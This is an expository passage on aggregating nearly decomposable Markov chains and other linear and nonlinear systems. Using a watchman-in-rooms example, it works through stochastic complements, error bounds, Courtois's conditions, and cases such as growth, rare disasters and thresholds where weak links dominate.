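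The improved small matrix gives the exact equilibrium but only approximates how the chain approaches it. Its slow eigenvalue is 0.9853, slightly further from the true 0.9851 than the simple estimate of 0.985. Fast-forwarding removes the time the chain spends elsewhere, and the corrected proportions apply to a chain that has reached equilibrium. While the watchman is still drifting away from room a, fewer returns reach a1 than in equilibrium, so the ratio between a1 and a2 stays a little closer to the local model's 3 to 1.

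The inverse in Meyer's formula involves every state outside the block, and Meerbach and colleagues note that this can make the calculation computationally demanding or even impossible for very large matrices. Tifenbach describes a simpler procedure that removes the outside states one at a time. Removing b1 leaves b2 with a 0.98 probability of staying put and a 0.02 probability of going to a1, and removing b2 then produces the 0.62. The total arithmetic is of the same order, and the procedure still uses every row of the matrix.

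The correction is unnecessary for *reversible* chains, in which the equilibrium flow between any two states is the same in both directions. Meerbach and colleagues show that if each state's probability of leaving its block is added to its probability of staying put, the local model of such a chain has the same equilibrium as the stochastic complement. Suppose the watchman used one ordinary door between a2 and b2, with probability 0.02 each way. The local proportions of 3 to 1 and 1 to 1 would then be exactly right, and he would spend exactly two thirds of his time in room a. The one-way doors make his actual chain irreversible. Ordinary heat conduction has the required symmetry, so Simon's building doesn't need the correction. Meerbach and colleagues were interested in simulated molecules, which tend to get stuck in one shape for a long time. If the simulation is reversible, rejecting every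 step that leaves a shape is enough to sample the states within it correctly.

Even then, the split between blocks is sensitive to small errors in the links. Suppose both of the watchman's links had a probability of 0.0002, and we measured the one from a2 with an error of up to 0.0001. The estimated long-run share of room a could be anything from 57 to 80 percent, although no forecast for the next step would change by more than 0.0001. Rounding errors inside a computer can have the same effect. *A Revised Stochastic Complementation Algorithm for Nearly Completely Decomposable Markov Chains* notes that many methods lose accuracy on such chains and presents one that computes their long-run distribution accurately, though a better algorithm cannot correct a badly measured link.

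A similar error can arise when finding the equilibrium by multiplying by the matrix until the result stops changing. Tifenbach explains that successive results can become nearly identical long before they are close to the limit. Ten steps after the watchman starts in a1, the probability that he is in room a changes by less than half a percentage point per step, but it is still 29 points above its final value.

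### Systems that are not Markov chains

In a Markov chain the total probability is always 1, which simplifies the calculation, but populations, electric charges and prices need not add up to a constant. Courtois had dealt with stochastic matrices, and in 1988 Iwasaki and Bhandari extended the aggregation procedure to other linear systems. They were working on artificial intelligence and wanted a formal basis for a habit of human reasoning. For example, an engineer who supplies power to a city block is more likely to calculate with the total load than with the loads of individual houses.

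Their procedure has two steps. First, add up the equations of all the variables in a block, which gives the rate of change of the block's total. Then replace each variable on the right-hand side by its settled share of its own block's total, taking the shares from the leading eigenvector of the isolated block. In their example with four species, call the populations x₁ to x₄, where the first two form one pair and the last two the other. Adding the equations of the first pair gives

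rate of change of (x₁ + x₂) = −51x₁ + 22.9x₂ + 0.001x₃ + 0.002x₄.

In the settled first pair, x₁ makes up 31.8 percent of the total and x₂ 68.2 percent. If y₁ and y₂ are the totals of the two pairs, the equation becomes

rate of change of y₁ = −0.565y₁ + 0.0017y₂.

The two large coefficients nearly cancel once weighted by their shares, since −51 × 0.3175 is about −16.2 and 22.9 × 0.6825 is about 15.6. Equal shares would have given a rate of about −14, which is about 25 times too fast. In a system like this, an aggregate with the wrong weights is not even roughly accurate. Iwasaki and Bhandari left a general analysis of the error to future work.

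They also dropped the requirement of one variable per block. Each block gets one aggregate for every eigenvalue on the slow side of a chosen threshold, so a block with two slowly fading patterns gets two. Similarly, a room with a heavy curtain across the middle would need two thermometers. This change makes the method more widely applicable but makes the aggregate system larger.

Other researchers in artificial intelligence were already using time scales to simplify models. Benjamin Kuipers simulated systems with a series of models ordered from fast to slow. While running one model, he treated slower variables as constant and faster ones as already in equilibrium. He did not explore how to derive the series from a single detailed model, and Iwasaki and Bhandari proposed using aggregation to do so.

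### What a block still receives from the others

Temperatures show most clearly what aggregation discards and keeps. If four cubicles average their temperatures at each step, using the weights in the watchman's table, all four end up at the same temperature. That temperature is an average of the starting temperatures, weighted by the watchman's long-run probabilities: 0.505 for a1, 0.163 for a2, 0.169 for b1 and 0.163 for b2.

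Suppose room a starts at 18 degrees and both cubicles of room b start at 28. Room a settles at 21.3 degrees. If only b1 starts 20 degrees warmer than the rest, room a settles at 21.4, and if only b2 does, it settles at 21.3. The average warmth of room b permanently raises room a's temperature by more than 3 degrees, but which cubicle was warm makes almost no difference. The average has to use the settled weights, which can be unequal. Inside room a, a degree in a1 counts about three times as much as a degree in a2.

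Ando and Simon paired the independent subsystems with an aggregate system. The subsystems, or blocks, can be treated as independent only while the links between them have had little time to act. Afterwards the blocks are coupled through their totals, and weaker links only delay this. If both links in the watchman's chain were a hundred times weaker, the rooms would take about a hundred times as long to reach equilibrium, but room a would still end up with about two thirds of the probability. The share a block ends up with depends on the leaks of all the blocks.

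The internal structure of another block can therefore matter only through its leaks. Suppose the watchman moved between b1 and b2 with a probability of 0.8 in each direction instead of 0.5. He would still divide his time in room b almost evenly, so the leak would stay close to 0.01, and his long-run share of time in room a would go from 0.668 to 0.669. If he instead moved from b1 to b2 with a probability of 0.2 and back with a probability of 0.8, he would spend only about a fifth of his time in room b at the cubicle with the exit. The leak would drop to about 0.004, and his long-run share of time in room a would drop to 0.446.

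The probability of a1 would fall from 0.505 to 0.337, although nothing in room a had changed. The local model of room a gives 0.75 in both cases. A planner whose horizon extends past T₁ therefore needs at least the other blocks' totals and leak rates, and it can't obtain either from inside its own block.

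## How large the error is

For an uncontrolled Markov chain, the coupling ε is enough to calculate how large a local model's error can be in the first few steps. The long-run error also depends on how quickly each block settles, so it can be large even when ε looks small.

### The first few steps

Suppose the watchman starts in room a. As long as he is there, he leaves at the next step with probability at most ε, so he stays with probability at least 1 − ε. The probability that he stays for t steps in a row is therefore at least (1 − ε)ᵗ, which gives

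probability of having left within t steps ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ ≤ tε.

The simpler bound, tε, holds because he has t chances to leave, each with probability at most ε, and the probability that he leaves at least once can't exceed the sum of those probabilities.

The same bound applies to the error of the local model. Imagine a second watchman who starts in the same cubicle and copies every move of the first, except that the doors out of his room are locked, so he stays put when the first one leaves. The second watchman follows the local model. The two can be in different places only if the first has left the room at some point. So for any event, such as "he is in a1 at step 5", the true probability and the local model's probability differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ. The largest difference over all events is the *total variation distance* between the two forecasts. It equals half the sum of the absolute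 differences between their probabilities for each state.

With ε = 0.02, the bound after five steps is 9.6 percent. The actual probability that he has left by then is 1.8 percent if he starts in a1, 4.2 percent if he starts in a2, and 2.4 percent if the room has already settled. The bound is too high because it is calculated as if every cubicle had an exit. Only a2 has one, and he spends about a quarter of his time there.

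We can do better by adding up the expected leaks. At each step, multiply the local model's probability for each cubicle by the probability of leaving from that cubicle, and sum the results over all the steps so far. This is a special case of a theorem that Michel and Siegle (2024), in *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains*, proved for almost any simplified model of a Markov chain. They showed that the error after k steps is at most the error in the starting distribution plus the errors that the simplified model makes in each single step, weighted by its own forecast of where the chain is. The proof relies on the fact that multiplying by a transition matrix never increases the total difference between two distributions, so old errors may persist but can't grow. (This fails in systems whose quantities can grow.)

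For a watchman who starts in a1, the bounds compare with the true error of the local model as follows.

| Steps | tε | 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ | Sum of expected leaks | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 10% | 9.6% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 20% | 18.3% | 4.4% | 4.1% |
| 46 | 92% | 60.5% | 22.4% | 16.3% |
| 300 | over 100% | 99.8% | over 100% | 32.9% |

The sum of expected leaks is very accurate for the first ten steps. Later it becomes too high, because it includes departures at the full rate even though the watchman is in room a less and less often, and because it leaves out his returns. Calculating the sum requires only the local model and a list of the exits with their probabilities, so someone who knows nothing about room b can do it.

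The difference between the bounds can be much larger than in this example. Suppose a room has one cubicle with an exit probability of 0.5, where he spends only 1 percent of his time. Then ε is 0.5, and the bound after five steps is 97 percent. If the room has settled, the expected leaks over those steps add up to only 2.5 percent. But if he starts in that cubicle, he has a 50 percent chance of leaving on the first step, so a forecaster who relies on the smaller figure has to know where he is.

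No better bound is possible from ε and t alone, because if every cubicle in the room had an exit probability of exactly ε, the probability of having left the room within t steps would be 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ.

For temperatures, the error is at most the total variation distance multiplied by the difference between the warmest and coldest starting temperatures. In the earlier example of two rooms at 20 and 18 degrees that exchange 1 percent of the difference every hour, this bound guarantees an error of at most half a degree for 28 hours, while the actual figure was about 34 hours. For a tenth of a degree, both figures are about five hours. The bound is close here because it doesn't account for temperature differences between cubicles, and each room has a single temperature.

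For a planner with horizon H that accepts an error of at most η, the local model is accurate enough whenever Hε ≤ η. With ε = 0.02 and η = 0.1, this allows a horizon of up to five steps, although the true limit for a settled room a is more than 20. The condition is sufficient even if the block settles slowly or never settles. It quantifies the prediction claim for a chain that runs by itself.

### Courtois's analysis of the approximation

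The tε bound is useless after 1/ε steps, which is 50 steps in the watchman example. From then on, the approximation comes from the aggregate matrix, which has one variable per room and whose error has different causes.

Courtois expressed the accuracy of the Simon–Ando approximation as a function of three properties of the chain: the coupling, ε; the *conditioning* of the blocks, meaning how much their eigenvalues and eigenvectors change when their entries change slightly; and the *indecomposability* of the blocks, which is low when a block is itself close to splitting in two.

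A tiny link can move the eigenvalues a long way if they are badly conditioned. Suppose the watchman walks a one-way corridor of ten cubicles, moving forward one cubicle at every step, and finally enters a room that he never leaves. The last room gives an eigenvalue of 1, and the other ten eigenvalues are 0. If he can return from the tenth cubicle to the first with a probability of one in ten billion, the ten zero eigenvalues all move to a distance of 0.1 from zero, because their tenth power has to equal the probability of going once around the loop. This shift is a billion times as large as the change in the matrix. In the watchman's two rooms, by contrast, a link of 0.02 moved no eigenvalue by more than 0.015.

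The usual measure of how strongly the states in a block are connected is the gap between 1 and the size of the block's second-largest eigenvalue. In a room with two cubicles where the probabilities of crossing are p and q, the second eigenvalue is 1 − p − q, so the gap is p + q if that sum is at most 1. The gap is 0.8 for room a and 1 for room b.

Textbooks usually give Courtois's sufficient condition for near complete decomposability, from his 1977 book *Decomposability*, in the form

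ε < ½ (1 − |λ₂|),

where λ₂ is the second eigenvalue of whichever isolated block has the smallest gap. The factor of one half has a simple explanation. Every block keeps at least 1 − ε of its probability at each step, which means that no eigenvalue of the aggregate matrix can be smaller in size than 1 − 2ε. The condition places this lower limit above the second eigenvalue of every block, so that differences between blocks outlast differences within them.

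For the watchman, the right-hand side is 0.4, and his coupling of 0.02 meets the condition easily. This fits the very small long-run error of his aggregate matrix.

### Slowing one room down

Suppose the watchman becomes a hundred times slower inside room a. He now goes from a1 to a2 with probability 0.002 instead of 0.2, and from a2 to a1 with probability 0.006 instead of 0.6. Room b and both links stay the same, so ε is still 0.02.

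The local model of room a still settles at three quarters in a1 and one quarter in a2, because the two probabilities have the same ratio as before. The aggregate matrix uses only these proportions and the links, so it doesn't change either. It still predicts that he spends two thirds of his time in room a.

In fact, a2 holds only 7.1 percent of room a's probability, and his long-run share of time in room a is 0.873. From a2, he is now more than three times as likely to leave room a (0.02) as to walk back to a1 (0.006). Whenever he returns from room b, he starts again in a1, where he stays for 500 steps on average. The local model leaves out these trips through room b, so it greatly overestimates the time he spends at the exit. His visits to room a last 700 steps on average, while the aggregate matrix gives 200.

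We can calculate the error for any speed. As the stochastic complement showed, leaving from a2 and coming back to a1 has the same effect on the proportions as an extra probability ε of moving from a2 to a1. Balancing the flows between the two cubicles then gives

share of a2 within room a = 0.25 / (1 + ε/gap).

The relative error in the local proportions thus depends on the ratio of ε to the gap, and not on ε alone.

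| Speed inside room a | Gap | ε/gap | Share of a2 (predicted 0.25) | Long-run share of room a (predicted 0.667) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.025 | 0.244 | 0.668 |
| 10 times slower | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.200 | 0.710 |
| 100 times slower | 0.008 | 2.5 | 0.071 | 0.873 |
| 1,000 times slower | 0.0008 | 25 | 0.010 | 0.981 |

Courtois's condition requires ε/gap to be less than 0.5, and only the first two of the four chains in the table meet it. The condition is useful for ruling out chains such as the last two, but meeting it doesn't guarantee a particular accuracy. For a chain just inside the limit, the true share of a2 would be about 0.167, so the predicted 0.25 would be 50% too high. Anyone who needs an accuracy of a few percent should look for a ratio of a few percent.

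Things go wrong in the chain that is 100 times slower because two patterns now fade at similar speeds, and neither is simply "the difference between the rooms". Apart from 1, the eigenvalues are 0.987, 0.975 and −0.010. The original chain had 0.985 and 0.185, so it was clear which pattern was slow.

Looking only at the sizes of the links would not reveal the problem. Meyer and Wessell measure how nearly uncoupled a symmetric matrix is by dividing the sum of the entries outside the blocks by the sum of all the entries. The same ratio for the watchman's matrix is 0.01 at every speed in the table. Meyer and Wessell add that no fixed value of their measure separates nearly uncoupled matrices from the rest, and that it is useful only for comparisons.

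Courtois also derived a procedure for estimates in ε², which uses the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the separate blocks. Corrections in powers of ε improve an estimate that is already good but can make a poor one worse, as the formula for the share of a2 shows. To first order in ε/gap, the share is 0.25 × (1 − ε/gap). For the original chain this gives 0.2438, against a true value of 0.2439, so the correction removes nearly all of the error. For the chain that is 100 times slower, it gives −0.375, which can't be a probability.

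In the slower room, the local model is still wrong by at most 9.6 percent after five steps, because the derivation doesn't depend on the room settling. The actual error is closer to the bound, because a watchman who starts in a2 now tends to stay beside the exit and has left within five steps with probability 9.5 percent. A planner with a short horizon can therefore use a local model of a slow block, but it can't assume that the block will reach its local equilibrium before the rest of the system affects it.

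### Rare events

All of these errors are absolute. A bound of 0.001 is reassuring if the local model gives an event a probability of 0.3. If the model gives the event a probability of 0.0001, the same bound allows a true probability anywhere from 0 to 0.0011, which is eleven times the model's estimate.

A small change to the original building shows how this can happen. Room a now has a cupboard, which the watchman enters from a1 with probability 0.0001 and leaves on the next step. The one-way door from b2 now opens into the cupboard instead of into a1. The local model leaves out that door and gives a probability of 0.000075 for finding him in the cupboard. If he starts in a1, the true probability after five steps is 0.00016, about twice as high, although the total error of the forecast is still less than 2 percent. In the long run the true probability is about 0.0033, or 44 times the local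 figure, because he enters the cupboard from room b on nearly all his visits.

The local model can understate a danger by much more than it can overstate one. Suppose we build the model by rescaling each row to add up to 1, so that the row for a2 becomes 0.60/0.98 and 0.38/0.98. Every true probability of moving within the room is then at least 1 − ε times the local one. A path of t steps inside the room multiplies t such probabilities, so the true probability of any event in the room is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ times the local forecast. After five steps, the local model can overstate a danger by at most about 11 percent. There is no similar limit on how far it can understate one, because it contains no information about what might enter from outside the room. Someone who uses a local model to check for rare accidents needs separate information about how other blocks could cause them.

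### Recent bounds for simplified chains

Michel and Siegle's theorem also covers models that merge states, such as the aggregate matrix for the two rooms. To forecast each cubicle's probability from that matrix, we multiply its room's probability by the cubicle's settled share of the room. If room a has settled, the forecast for the four cubicles after one step is 0.746, 0.249, 0.0025 and 0.0025, while the true probabilities are 0.750, 0.245, 0.005 and 0. The total variation distance between the forecast and true probabilities is about 0.006 for a start in room a and 0.0075 for a start in room b.

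The theorem then limits the error to 0.75 percentage points per step, if the starting proportions are right. Michel and Siegle proved that a bound of this type is tight for a single step, meaning that some starting point produces exactly that error. Over many steps it can be far too high. After 46 steps it allows an error of 34.5 percent, while the actual error for a settled start in room a is less than 1 percent. The bound is so much higher because it adds up the errors from each step as if they all lasted. Most of each step's error is a slight error in the proportions inside a room, which corrects itself within a step or two.

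Slowing down room a doesn't change the one-step errors of the aggregate matrix, so a bound that uses only those errors is the same at every speed in the table above. But the long-run error rises from 0.8 percentage points in the original chain to 31 points in the chain that is 100 times slower, because the slow room doesn't correct its proportions. The bound has to be large enough to cover both cases.

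For the same reason, a distribution that hardly changes in one step may be far from the long-run distribution. Michel and Siegle bound how much an estimated long-run distribution changes in one step, and warn that this does not bound its distance from the true one. In one of their examples, with three states, the absolute errors of the estimate add up to 0.351, while the one-step measure is 0.344. In another, the estimate is exact, but the measure is 0.25. The discrepancy can be much larger in a nearly decomposable chain. With room a slowed a hundredfold, the estimate from the aggregate matrix changes by only 0.7 percentage points in one step but is wrong by 31 points.

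Their theorem requires a chain with fixed probabilities and a known transition matrix, but it doesn't require weak links between the groups. The main difficulty is finding good groups. Michel and Siegle point out that finding the smallest set of groups for a chosen accuracy would generally take longer than computing the exact answer from the full chain, so they tested faster, approximate methods. They compared these methods by the size of the resulting error bounds, not by how close the bounds were to the actual errors. They also derived a bound that is available before the groups are chosen, based on how similar the incoming probabilities of the states in each group must be. In practice, this bound always seemed to be much larger than the one-step error it was meant to limit.

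*Wasserstein error bounds for aggregations of continuous-time Markov chains* (Michel, 2025) takes into account that errors can fade. It measures them by the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. By this measure, placing the watchman one cubicle away from his true position is a smaller error than placing him at the other end of the building. Total variation is the special case in which all distinct states are equally far apart.

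Michel's bound depends on the chain's *curvature*, K, a guaranteed rate at which two distributions move towards each other as the chain runs. Each moment adds new error and removes at least a fraction K of the existing error. If K is positive, the bound levels off at the rate of new error divided by K, an improvement on the earlier linear bound. If K is negative, the bound grows exponentially, as it did when Michel defined a distance between states for models from the literature.

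This method works poorly for nearly decomposable chains. Two distributions that start in different blocks can approach each other no faster than the slow mode fades, so K can't exceed the gap of the whole chain, which is 0.015 for the watchman. If we measure his errors by total variation, K is zero, because a watchman in a1 and one in b1 can't reach the same cubicle in one step. The bound then grows linearly again, even though the errors inside each room disappear quickly.

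A bound that separates errors inside the blocks from errors between them can avoid this problem. Hu, Taylor and Zhang (2026), in *Harmonic-Mean Aggregation of Continuous-Time Markov Chains with Reachability Error Bounds*, give such a bound for the probability that a chain reaches a goal within a given time. For each block, they limit the average error and how far the errors of individual states can differ from that average. A small system of equations describes how each limit increases the other and how both shrink over time. The equations use the simplified model's forecasts, so the bound can be computed without the full chain's goal probabilities. Sending the process to the wrong neighbouring block adds little to the bound if the process is about as likely to reach the goal from there as from the right block.

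Their method weights each state in a block by the average time the process waits there before its next move. Their worked example merges two states. From the first, the process moves to the second state or to the goal, each at a rate of 1 per unit of time. From the second, it moves to the goal at a rate of 6 and to a dead end at a rate of 2. The average waits are 1/2 and 1/8, so the states get weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the process moves from the merged state to the goal at a rate of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.

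| Starting from the first state | Full chain | Merged chain | Actual error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reached within one unit of time | 0.740 | 0.758 | 0.018 | 0.138 |
| Goal reached eventually | 0.875 | 0.833 | 0.042 | 0.125 |

Their equations give the bounds in the last column. The bound is nearly eight times the actual error after one unit of time and three times the error in the long run, but it doesn't grow without limit. The links in this example are not weak, so the method doesn't need near decomposability. It does require the process to stop once it reaches the goal, and no block can contain both goal states and other states. Hu and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, and left tests on realistic models to future work.

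Computing the coefficients of this bound requires the transition rates of the entire chain, as does computing Michel and Siegle's bound for the aggregate matrix. Someone who knows only one block can't calculate either bound and has to rely on the exit probabilities and the sum of expected leaks, which remain informative only for the first part of the watchman's journey.

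## Systems in which weak links matter early

In the watchman's chain, halving the coupling roughly doubles the time for which a local model stays accurate, because total probability can't grow, errors don't multiply, the doors never change, and the rooms really are separate groups. Many systems lack at least one of these properties. In some of them, a link of strength one in a million dominates the system's behavior within a couple of hundred steps, even without a planner.

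### Growth in the other block

Suppose a mould lives in room a, where its population stays level, and one spore in a million drifts into room b at each step. Room b is damp, so the mould there multiplies by e^0.1, or about 1.105, at every step. If room a holds one unit of mould and room b starts empty, then after t steps room b holds

ε (e^(0.1t) − 1) / (e^0.1 − 1), with ε = 10⁻⁶.

| Step | Mould in room b, relative to room a |
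|---|---|
| 50 | 0.14% |
| 100 | 21% |
| 116 | 104% |
| 150 | 31 times as much |

If mould didn't grow in room b, the same link would need a million steps to carry over as much mould as room a holds. Growth cuts this to 116 steps, because the first spores to arrive have the longest time to multiply.

The crossover time depends on the logarithm of the coupling. If we ignore constants, room b overtakes room a when ε × e^(0.1t) reaches 1, which gives t = log(1/ε)/0.1, or about 138 steps. Including the constants brings this down to 116. Making the link a thousand times weaker would postpone the crossover by only 69 steps, whereas in a Markov chain it would make the short-run window about a thousand times longer.

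The bound tε relied on the assumption that multiplying by the matrix never enlarges a difference, which fails here. The theorem still holds, because for any number of steps there is a coupling weak enough to keep the error small, but that coupling may have to be extremely weak. To keep the mould in room b below 1 percent of that in room a for 200 steps, ε can be no larger than about 2 × 10⁻¹². For a Markov chain, 5 × 10⁻⁵ would be enough to keep the error below 1 percent for as long.

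Room a is eventually affected too. If one spore in a million also drifts back from room b at each step, the mould descended from these returning spores is as large as room a's original population by about step 231. Someone who studied only room a would see a stable population and a negligible leak, and would have no reason to expect this growth.

In a similar case from evolution, Shpak and colleagues treat a group of similar genotypes as a block and mutation as the link between blocks. If one group has much higher fitness than another, its descendants can fill the whole population before the less fit group has reached its local equilibrium. They conclude that large differences in fitness between groups are incompatible with the Simon–Ando pattern. The pattern therefore does not apply, for example, to the stage of Sewall Wright's "shifting balance" theory in which populations around different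 fitness peaks compete with one another.

### Rare disasters and long-term prices

Prices can behave like the mould even when the underlying probabilities form an ordinary Markov chain. The price of a future payment is an average over possible outcomes that gives extra weight to bad times, because people value money more when they have become poorer. These weights multiply from year to year, so the rows of the matrix that produces prices don't add up to 1. A state that the economy seldom enters can therefore have a large effect on a long-term price.

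Lu and Stachurski (2026), in *Rare States and Long-Run Pricing*, derived a formula for when this happens. Suppose that, without the rare links, prices follow one long-run rate, and that the links give access to a group of states with a higher rate. The contribution of that group starts out very small and overtakes the rest at a payment date of roughly

t = (d/Δ) × log(1/ε).

Here Δ is the difference between the two rates. If every rare link has a strength of order ε, d is the smallest number of rare links on a route from the present state to the high-rate group and then to a state in which the payment is made. The mould in room b has d = 1, while the descendants that return to room a have d = 2, so they take about twice as long.

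Lu and Stachurski apply this to an economy with a normal state and a disaster state. The economy has a 1.75 percent chance of entering a disaster each year, in line with historical estimates of 1.5 to 2 percent. Consumption falls by about a tenth on entry, then stops growing on average and becomes much more volatile until the economy recovers. Long disasters are less likely than short ones, but the weight on payments received after a long disaster can rise faster than the probability falls. In one calculation, the economy starts in a disaster and the payment is due in 50 years. If the economy recovers by then, there is only a 0.062 percent chance that it does so in the last ten years, yet these late recoveries account for 36.8 percent of the value that comes from recovering.

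If the economy starts in the normal state, the disaster component of the price of a fixed, inflation-adjusted payment grows as follows.

| Average length of a disaster | Payment date at which the component reaches half the price | Its share of the price of a payment due in 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 7.14 years | 4.34 years | 94.5% |
| 6.25 years | 2.36 years | 95.0% |
| 5.56 years | already just over half at the start | 95.8% |

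In the case with the longest disasters, the economy is in a disaster only about 11 percent of the time, so the shares of about 95 percent are not probabilities of disaster. The component also involves both states. It gets its name because its rate approaches that of the disaster state as disasters become rarer.

In the same case, Lu and Stachurski's equations give a price of 0.901 today for one unit due in a year. Leaving out disasters lowers the price to 0.890, which is only about 1 percent too low. For one unit due in 25 years, leaving them out lowers the price from 0.238 to 0.054, less than a quarter of what it should be.

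However, the example doesn't test the logarithmic formula. For the longest disasters, the exact crossover is at 4.34 years, but the formula gives 52 years without its constant term and about 3.4 years with it. The approximation may be poor at these values, as Lu and Stachurski warn, because an entry rate of 1.75 percent isn't small compared with a Δ of about 7.7 percent a year. They also describe their inputs as illustrative. With disasters ruled out, the model implies an interest rate of 11.7 percent after inflation, which is unrealistic for normal times.

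The result also depends on which payment is priced. With disasters that last 5.56 years on average, Δ is positive for a fixed payment but negative for one that rises and falls with consumption. In the second case the disaster state never takes over, although the economy and the links are the same.

### Similar decay rates and a one-way link

Weak links can also accumulate in a system where everything decays. Suppose two tanks each lose 1 percent of their water every hour, and a tenth of what the upper tank loses drips into the lower one. The coupling is 0.001, and nothing flows back up. If the upper tank starts with one unit of water and the lower one is empty, after t hours the lower tank holds

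ε t λ^(t−1), with λ = 0.99.

This peaks at about 37ε, around hour 100. If the upper tank starts with 1,000 litres, the lower tank receives 1 litre in the first hour and holds 37 litres at the peak. If the lower tank lost half its water every hour, it would never hold more than about 1.9 litres. The link is the same in both cases, but more water accumulates when the lower tank leaks slowly.

The standard proof splits Aᵗ into separate powers of eigenvalues that all differ, and here they don't. Both eigenvalues are 0.99 whatever the value of ε, so they give no sign that the link exists. Making them slightly different restores the formula but doesn't remove the effect. If the lower tank kept 98.9 percent of its water each hour, its contents would be

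1,000ε × (0.99ᵗ − 0.989ᵗ).

The two terms almost cancel at first and then move apart, and the lower tank still reaches about 35ε at hour 100.

The bound tε holds for the tanks because the total amount of water can't grow. It allows up to 100 litres in the lower tank by hour 100, so it would be a mistake to assume that a link of 0.001 has an effect of about 0.001.

Where nothing has to be conserved, as with prices or orders between firms, the coupling can exceed the rate of loss. The total disturbance can then grow before it fades, which engineers call *transient growth*. With λ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, a disturbance of size 1 in the first variable leads to a combined disturbance of about 2.26 at step 80. The system is stable because every eigenvalue is below 1, but someone who watched it for 80 steps would probably conclude that it was unstable.

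*Time Scale Separation and Hierarchical Control with the Koopman Operator* (2025) reports a case in which links between fast and slow variables increase temporary growth. Its models use the Koopman operator, which represents a nonlinear system by a linear one with more variables. The largest temporary growth was at least 3.5-fold for the slow variables alone and at least 7.8-fold when the model included feedback between the fast and slow variables. The model was close to instability even without the feedback, so these figures don't indicate how common the problem is.

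### Thresholds

In a linear system, a small change in one variable has a proportionally small effect on the others at any given time. A light switch, by contrast, hardly moves under a slowly increasing push, then flips.

The equation x′ = x − x³ + y has the same property. Here x′ is the rate of change of x, and y is an influence from another block that rises by 0.001 per unit of time. For a fixed y, x settles at a value where x − x³ + y = 0. The stable values are as follows.

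| y | Lower resting point | Upper resting point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.20 | −0.88 | 1.09 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 1.15 |
| 0.39 | none | 1.16 |

If x starts at −1, it follows the lower resting point until y passes 0.385, where that point disappears. Then x jumps to about 1.16. A local model built when y is 0.38 treats y as fixed and predicts that x will stay at −0.63 forever, but about 25 time units later x has jumped to the other side, and y has changed by only about 0.025.

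A slower drift delays the jump but doesn't make it noticeably smaller. Moving y back to 0.38 doesn't undo the jump, because x stays near the upper resting point until y falls below −0.385. This dependence on the past is called *hysteresis*.

The separation of time scales also weakens before the jump. When y is 0, a small deviation of x from its lower resting point, −1, fades at a rate of 2 per unit of time, but when y is 0.38 the rate is only 0.19. A linear system has the same decay rates everywhere, but here the fast variable becomes slow near the jump, where its speed matters most.

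Some nonlinear systems do keep their separation. Schlicht (1985), in *Isolation and Aggregation in Economics*, proved a "moving equilibrium" theorem for systems with fast and slow variables. Its main conditions are these:

- For every fixed value of the slow variables, the fast ones approach a stable set of states from any starting point.
- The slow variables move in the same way wherever in that set the fast ones are.
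- The simplified system, in which the fast variables are always in their stable set, is itself stable.

If the fast variables are then fast enough, the full system ends up close to where the simplified one does. (The theorem also requires certain functions to be smooth.)

Schlicht's own example is a market in which the price adjusts quickly and supply slowly. Suppose demand falls by one unit when the price rises by one, and the price at which producers keep supply unchanged rises by one for each extra unit supplied. If the price adjusts ten times as fast as supply, the simplified model predicts that the market approaches equilibrium at a rate of 2, while the true rate is about 2.3. If the price adjusts a hundred times as fast, the true rate is 2.02. The predicted equilibrium is exact in both cases.

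The threshold example fits these conditions less well. When y is between −0.385 and 0.385, x has two stable resting points, so y alone doesn't determine x. If the drift of y also depends on x, the second condition fails. Schlicht recognised that moving equilibria can jump, and noted that Nicholas Kaldor used such jumps in 1940 to explain business cycles.

*Timescale Separation Through the Lens of Operator Theory* (2026) gives another sufficient condition, based on the slow system that remains once the fast variables have settled. If each step of that system brings any two states closer by at least a fixed proportion, the timescales are sufficiently separated, and some further conditions hold, the full system converges to a single resting point. Two copies of the threshold system with the same y can stay on different branches, so no single slow system describes them both.

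Fisher's 1963 extension covers a class of economic models in which prices in one period determine prices in the next. It assumes constant returns to scale, so the cost of producing one unit depends only on input prices, not on how many units are produced. If all input prices double, the cost doubles too, so no absolute price level can act like the 0.385 in the example. Fisher reinterpreted an earlier model of balanced growth in terms of prices and relaxed its assumption that the variables always push one another in the same direction. The long-run results mentioned earlier cover economies that split into separate parts, or nearly do, but they don't establish how long a local forecast will last.

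Hysteresis can also make a fast mechanism behave like a slow variable. *Top-Level Operational Equilibrium* (2026) gives the example of an autoscaler, a program that adds or removes copies of a computer service as demand changes. It may react within seconds, but one built to resist frequent changes can keep the same number of copies for as long as the rest of the system takes to settle. Averaging over its states would then give the wrong result, because the relevant timescale is how long a state lasts, and the reaction time may be a poor guide to that.

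### Links that strengthen over time

The theorem takes powers of one fixed matrix, but real links change through wear, weather or, as a later section discusses, a planner's own actions. The simple error bound still works if we add up the coupling at each step instead of multiplying a single value by t. Suppose the watchman's doors begin with a probability of 0.0002. If that probability stays constant, the local model is wrong by at most 2 percent over 100 steps. If the locks wear so that the probability rises by 5 percent at every step, the bound passes 2 percent at step 37 and is above 50 percent by step 100.

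Opening a door briefly can let as much probability out of a room as a weak link does over a long period. Once room a has settled, a quarter of its probability is in a2, so a link of 0.0002 carries 0.00005 out of the room per step. If someone leaves the door open for one step and the watchman goes through it from a2 with probability 0.38, about 0.095 leaves in that step, as much as the ordinary leak would carry in 1,900 steps. The average coupling over a long period is therefore a reliable guide only if it includes the rare occasions when the door is open.

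What passes through a link can also strengthen it. Water that seeps through an earth dam carries soil away and widens its channel. Suppose the amount that crosses at each step is one millionth plus a tenth of everything that has crossed so far. The total reaches 1 percent at step 73, whereas with a constant link of one millionth it would take 10,000 steps. The crossover time is again logarithmic, although nothing grows inside either block.

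Under Schlicht's "isolation principle," an analyst may treat a factor as fixed only if it changes slowly compared with the process under study and that process has little effect on it. The worn lock violates the first requirement, and the dam violates the second. A small coupling today is not enough to meet either requirement, because both concern how the coupling will change.

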